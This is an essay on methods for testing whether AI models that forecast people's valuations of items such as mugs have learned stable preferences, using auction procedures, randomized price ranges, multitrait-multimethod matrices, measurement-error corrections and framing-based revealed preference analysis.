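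Economists have tested statistical methods in this way. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) reports an experiment in which 120 people bid in auctions and the experimenters set each bidder's value. Some bidders knew their value from the start, while others had to work it out from their payoffs. The second condition is closer to buying a mug, because nobody tells buyers what a mug is worth to them.

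In experiments with known values, AI models have mostly bid rather than forecast other people's bids. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) compares four language models in two auctions where truthful bidding is best. In sealed second-price auctions, they bid below their assigned values by an average of $0.50 to $5.30. When the price rose step by step until bidders dropped out, the average shortfall was $0.10 to $1.20. The models knew their values in both auctions, so the procedure caused the difference in their bids. A developer who asks a model what something is worth to a person should therefore ask in more than one way.

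Even a model that passes the harder version with cards might fail with mugs.

### A procedure absent from training

In a transfer test, a developer might train a model on BDM bids and check whether it predicts which of the same people will buy the same items at posted prices. Earlier transfer studies changed the participants or the lotteries, so a drop in accuracy had several possible causes. Some existing data would allow a cleaner test. Chapman and colleagues collected buying and selling prices from the same people, and O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed choices and valuations from the same people. Both datasets cover only lotteries.

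A model can fail this test even if it has everyone's preferences right. People asked for their willingness to pay often give a multiple of 5, and *LLM-SAA* (2026) reports that a language model's answers cluster at the same amounts. Someone who says 10 pesos may be willing to pay 11. A model that has learned to give rounded answers would wrongly predict a sharp fall in sales just above 10 pesos if it treated those answers as exact. To avoid penalising such mistakes, the developer can show the model how other people respond to posted prices, but not any purchases by the people in the test.

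A model can also pass for the wrong reason if both procedures share an artifact. For example, if the bidders and the shoppers all saw a sign with a price of $12, its effect on their answers would carry over from one procedure to the other.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) compared procedures using models' own answers. Alexander and Kling asked six language models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at a given annual tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes every time for a household earning $75,000, even at $3,000 a year. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked for the most a household earning $100,000 should pay, and Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. The richer household should be willing to pay at least as much, so these answers can't all come from one stable value. Haiku may just favour "yes", since Alexander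 and Kling did not swap the order of the two options.

### Random price ranges

Suppose a developer randomly gives some buyers a price range up to $10 and others a range up to $20. In the earlier example, Cara values a mug at $4 but would bid $4.40 with the narrower range and $6.40 with the wider one. A model that has learned both her value and the effect of the range should predict both bids and infer a value of $4 in each case. The developer could get the inferred value by asking the model to predict what she would pay in a shop with no announced prices.

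Most datasets don't allow this test. Kirk and colleagues collected 8,460 valuations of AI models, but every slider ran from $0 to $10. A model trained on these valuations would have no data on how people respond to a wider slider.

To pass, a model must infer values that stay fixed when the elicitation procedure changes but differ between people, and other evidence must support those differences. Stability alone is not enough, because a model that predicts $4.99 for everyone would never change its prediction.

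Buyers should know that the price range was chosen at random, so that they don't take high prices as a sign of quality. Each buyer should also see only one range, because in the study by Mazar and colleagues, prices had a much smaller effect on students who bid under both sets of prices.

Researchers have tested how changes in the procedure affect models' answers. Gui and Toubia compared people's and models' purchases at randomly chosen prices. Reusens and colleagues tested whether their estimates of models' willingness to pay stayed stable when they changed the order of the options, the wording and the currency. Llama 3.3 70B seemed the least stable when they reworded the question. Neither team tested whether a new procedure changes a model's forecast of a person's bid but not its estimate of that person's value.

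### What people do later

Suppose the price drawn for the mug is $5. Cara buys it if she saw the wider range but not if she saw the narrower one. A week later, the experimenter offers to buy it back for $5. If the mug is worth $4 to her, she should accept. If the wider range made her value it at $6.40, she should refuse. A model that had learned her value would predict that she accepts.

If she accepts, that is fairly good evidence that her bid was too high. A refusal is harder to interpret, because owners often ask for more than they would have paid, and people try to stay consistent with earlier decisions. Comparing return rates between the two ranges would help. If the wider range only distracts people, more of its buyers should later give up the mug.

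Repeat purchases are useful because people make them without an experimenter present, but they can reflect habit as much as enjoyment. They also exist only for people who already bought the item. Regret is even weaker evidence of preferences. A buyer may regret paying $5 for a mug because a friend found the same one for $3, and still like the mug. People's explanations of their choices can also be badly wrong, as Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed.

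Researchers can also ask people to reconsider their answers, or repeat the question later. Ghafouri and colleagues list stability over time and agreement with actual behaviour among the signs of a genuine preference. But they warn that consistency checks can't reveal when a rater interprets a question differently from the developer. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers even if the developer wanted to know whether the replies were comforting.

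### Comparing several items and procedures at once

Scores on personality tests similarly depend partly on the trait and partly on the method of measuring it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. For valuations, the traits are how much people value each item, and the methods are the elicitation procedures.

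The matrix below uses invented numbers. People value a mug and a box of chocolates, first through BDM bids and then through yes-or-no choices at shop prices. The figures in brackets are correlations between people's first and second answers to the same question.

| | Mug, bid | Chocolates, bid | Mug, choices | Chocolates, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, bid | (0.80) | | | |
| Chocolates, bid | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
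| Mug, choices | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.50) | |
| Chocolates, choices | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | (0.50) |

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria:

- Measures of the same item by different procedures should be clearly correlated. Here the correlation is 0.30.
- That correlation should be higher than the one between different items measured by different procedures. It is, since 0.30 is more than 0.10.
- It should also be higher than the correlation between different items measured by the same procedure. It isn't, because the two bids have a correlation of 0.60.
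- The items should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever procedure is used. Checking this requires at least three items.

In this example, some people bid high on everything, so a person's bid for the mug predicts their bid for chocolates better than it predicts whether they will buy the mug in a shop. The difference between 0.60 and 0.10 shows how much the bidding procedure contributes. The gap can be larger in real data. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

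The numbers in the matrix are based on the assumption that 30% of the variation in bids comes from how much people value the item, 50% from their general tendency to bid high or low, and 20% from noise. For choices, the shares are 30%, 20% and 50%. The values of the two items have a correlation of one third, and the general tendencies in bids and choices are unrelated. The next table shows how two hypothetical models' forecasts for the mug would correlate with each measure.

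| What the model has learned | Mug bids | Chocolate bids | Mug choices | Chocolate choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How high each person tends to bid | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| How much each person values the mug | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

A developer who looked only at mug bids would prefer the first model, which has learned nothing about who wants a mug.

The comparison works best when the procedures have little in common. Campbell and Fiske describe agreement between very similar methods as reliability, and agreement between very different ones as validity. Bids at two price ranges are similar enough to agree for reasons unrelated to value. In the experiment by Horlick and colleagues, the same people's asking prices correlated at 0.52 between the ranges up to $4 and up to $6, and at 0.42 between the ranges up to $6 and up to $12. The card was worth $3 to everyone, so this agreement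 must have come from stable differences in how people answer.

In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the original multitrait-multimethod matrix mixes real differences with random error, has no formal tests and can confuse traits with methods. They propose asking several questions for each combination of trait and method, removing the error statistically, and then testing the criteria. They also allow that the method may matter in its own right. This seems sensible for buying and selling prices, because part of the gap between them may reflect a real dislike of losing things.

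### Asking twice to remove noise

Random error makes two measures look less closely related than they are. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed ways to correct for this, using repeated paid surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. If people answer the same question twice and the errors are independent, any correlation between the two sets of answers must come from something that affects both. An analyst can therefore use one answer to predict the other, then use the prediction in a regression instead of the noisy answer.

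For correlations, there is an older and simpler correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation/√(*r*₁·*r*₂)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations between repeated answers under each procedure. For the mug, this gives 0.30/√(0.80 × 0.50), or about 0.47. In the invented example, people value the mug the same whether they are bidding or choosing, so a correction that removed everything except value would give 1. The result is lower because this correction removes only noise that varies between repeated answers, not artifacts that the procedure produces every time, such as a person's tendency to bid high.

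Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv replicated three classic experiments and found that correcting for measurement error changed the results substantially. They warn that noisy control variables can lead researchers to "discover" effects that aren't new. Suppose an AI model's forecasts help to predict purchases even after a developer controls for each person's latest bid. If the model learned from the person's earlier bids, its forecasts may help only because they average out some of the noise in the latest one. The developer could mistake this for evidence that the model has found a preference the bid didn't reflect.

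### People whose choices agree

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to estimate the preferences of people who would choose the same option however a question is framed, even if each person answers only once. In its example, an internet company wants to use customers' data for advertising. 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in, compared with 65% when they have to opt out.

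Suppose the default can only pull people toward itself. Anyone who chooses against it would then have made the same choice under the other default. So 40% of customers would always allow the use of their data and 35% would always refuse, which makes 75% consistent. Among them, 40/75, or 53%, prefer to allow it. The other 25% follow the default, and their choices don't show what they want. The share of all customers who prefer to allow it could be anywhere from 40% to 65%.

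A developer could do the same with price ranges. If 40% of people bid at least $5 for a mug when shown the narrower range and 65% do when shown the wider one, then 53% of the consistent bidders value it at $5 or more. The developer could check an AI model's inferred values against this figure, although nobody seems to have tried this.

The method depends on four assumptions:

1. The frame doesn't change what people prefer.
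2. Which frame a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as with random assignment.
3. People who choose consistently choose what they prefer.
4. The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

The third assumption fails for price ranges if both ranges raise bids above people's values, as they do for Cara. The fourth is also doubtful, because a few people in Urbancic's cookie experiment bid less when prices were higher. Without the fourth assumption, the 53% becomes a lower limit for consistent people, and the share of the whole population who value the mug at $5 or more could be anything from 5% to 100%.

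Consistent people may also want different things from everyone else. Goldin and Reck applied their method to company pension plans and found that employees' preferences for joining were strongly related to how much the default influenced them. They suggest adjusting for differences such as education, or randomly making some people easier to influence, for instance by asking them to remember a ten-digit number while they choose.

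### A model that has learned the tests

The main objection to all these tests is that a model could pass them without representing how much a person values anything. It might have learned separate forecasts for bids at the narrower range, bids at the wider range, shop purchases, and returns. It could even learn the expected answer to "What is the card worth to this person?" separately.

Language models may also have read about the tests. Alexander and Kling left out the published name of their water-quality scale because the models in their study might know what economists expect, but this only reduces the risk. They add that a model could give sensible answers by following a rule of thumb, such as recommending a fixed share of the household's income and reducing it for rivers further away. The two newest models passed every theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score, yet at an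 income of $75,000 they gave values about four and six times the human averages.

Tests that use new, unannounced procedures should therefore carry the most weight. After the developer finishes training the model, an outside evaluator could invent a procedure in which people trade mugs for bus tickets, or rank ten items knowing that they will receive one of their top three. The model could not have learned that procedure's quirks. The evaluator should also write down beforehand what each hypothesis predicts, since almost any result can look reasonable afterwards.

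One reply to the objection is to compare how many numbers different models need to predict the same answers. Suppose 1,000 people value ten items under six procedures, giving 60,000 answers. A model with a separate forecast for every answer needs 60,000 numbers. A compact model could use 10,000 values, one for each person and item, plus two numbers for each procedure (the weight it gives to the value and a fixed amount it adds), for a total of 10,012. If the compact model predicts nearly as well, and needs only two more numbers to predict another 10,000 answers under a seventh procedure, that is some evidence that it has found something people bring to every procedure. A developer could restrict a neural network in the same way by making all its forecasts for a given person and item depend on a single value.

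Even a good fit can't show whether a mug is worth $4 or $8, because doubling every value and halving every weight would leave all the forecasts unchanged. Cards of known value could show which scale is right, if the procedures affect cards and mugs in the same way. The estimated values would also include any artifact common to all the procedures.

One number for each person and item may not be enough, either. Chapman and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's buying and selling prices for lottery tickets, so a compact model should predict at least one of the two prices badly. The developer would then need two values for each person, one for getting a ticket and one for giving it up.
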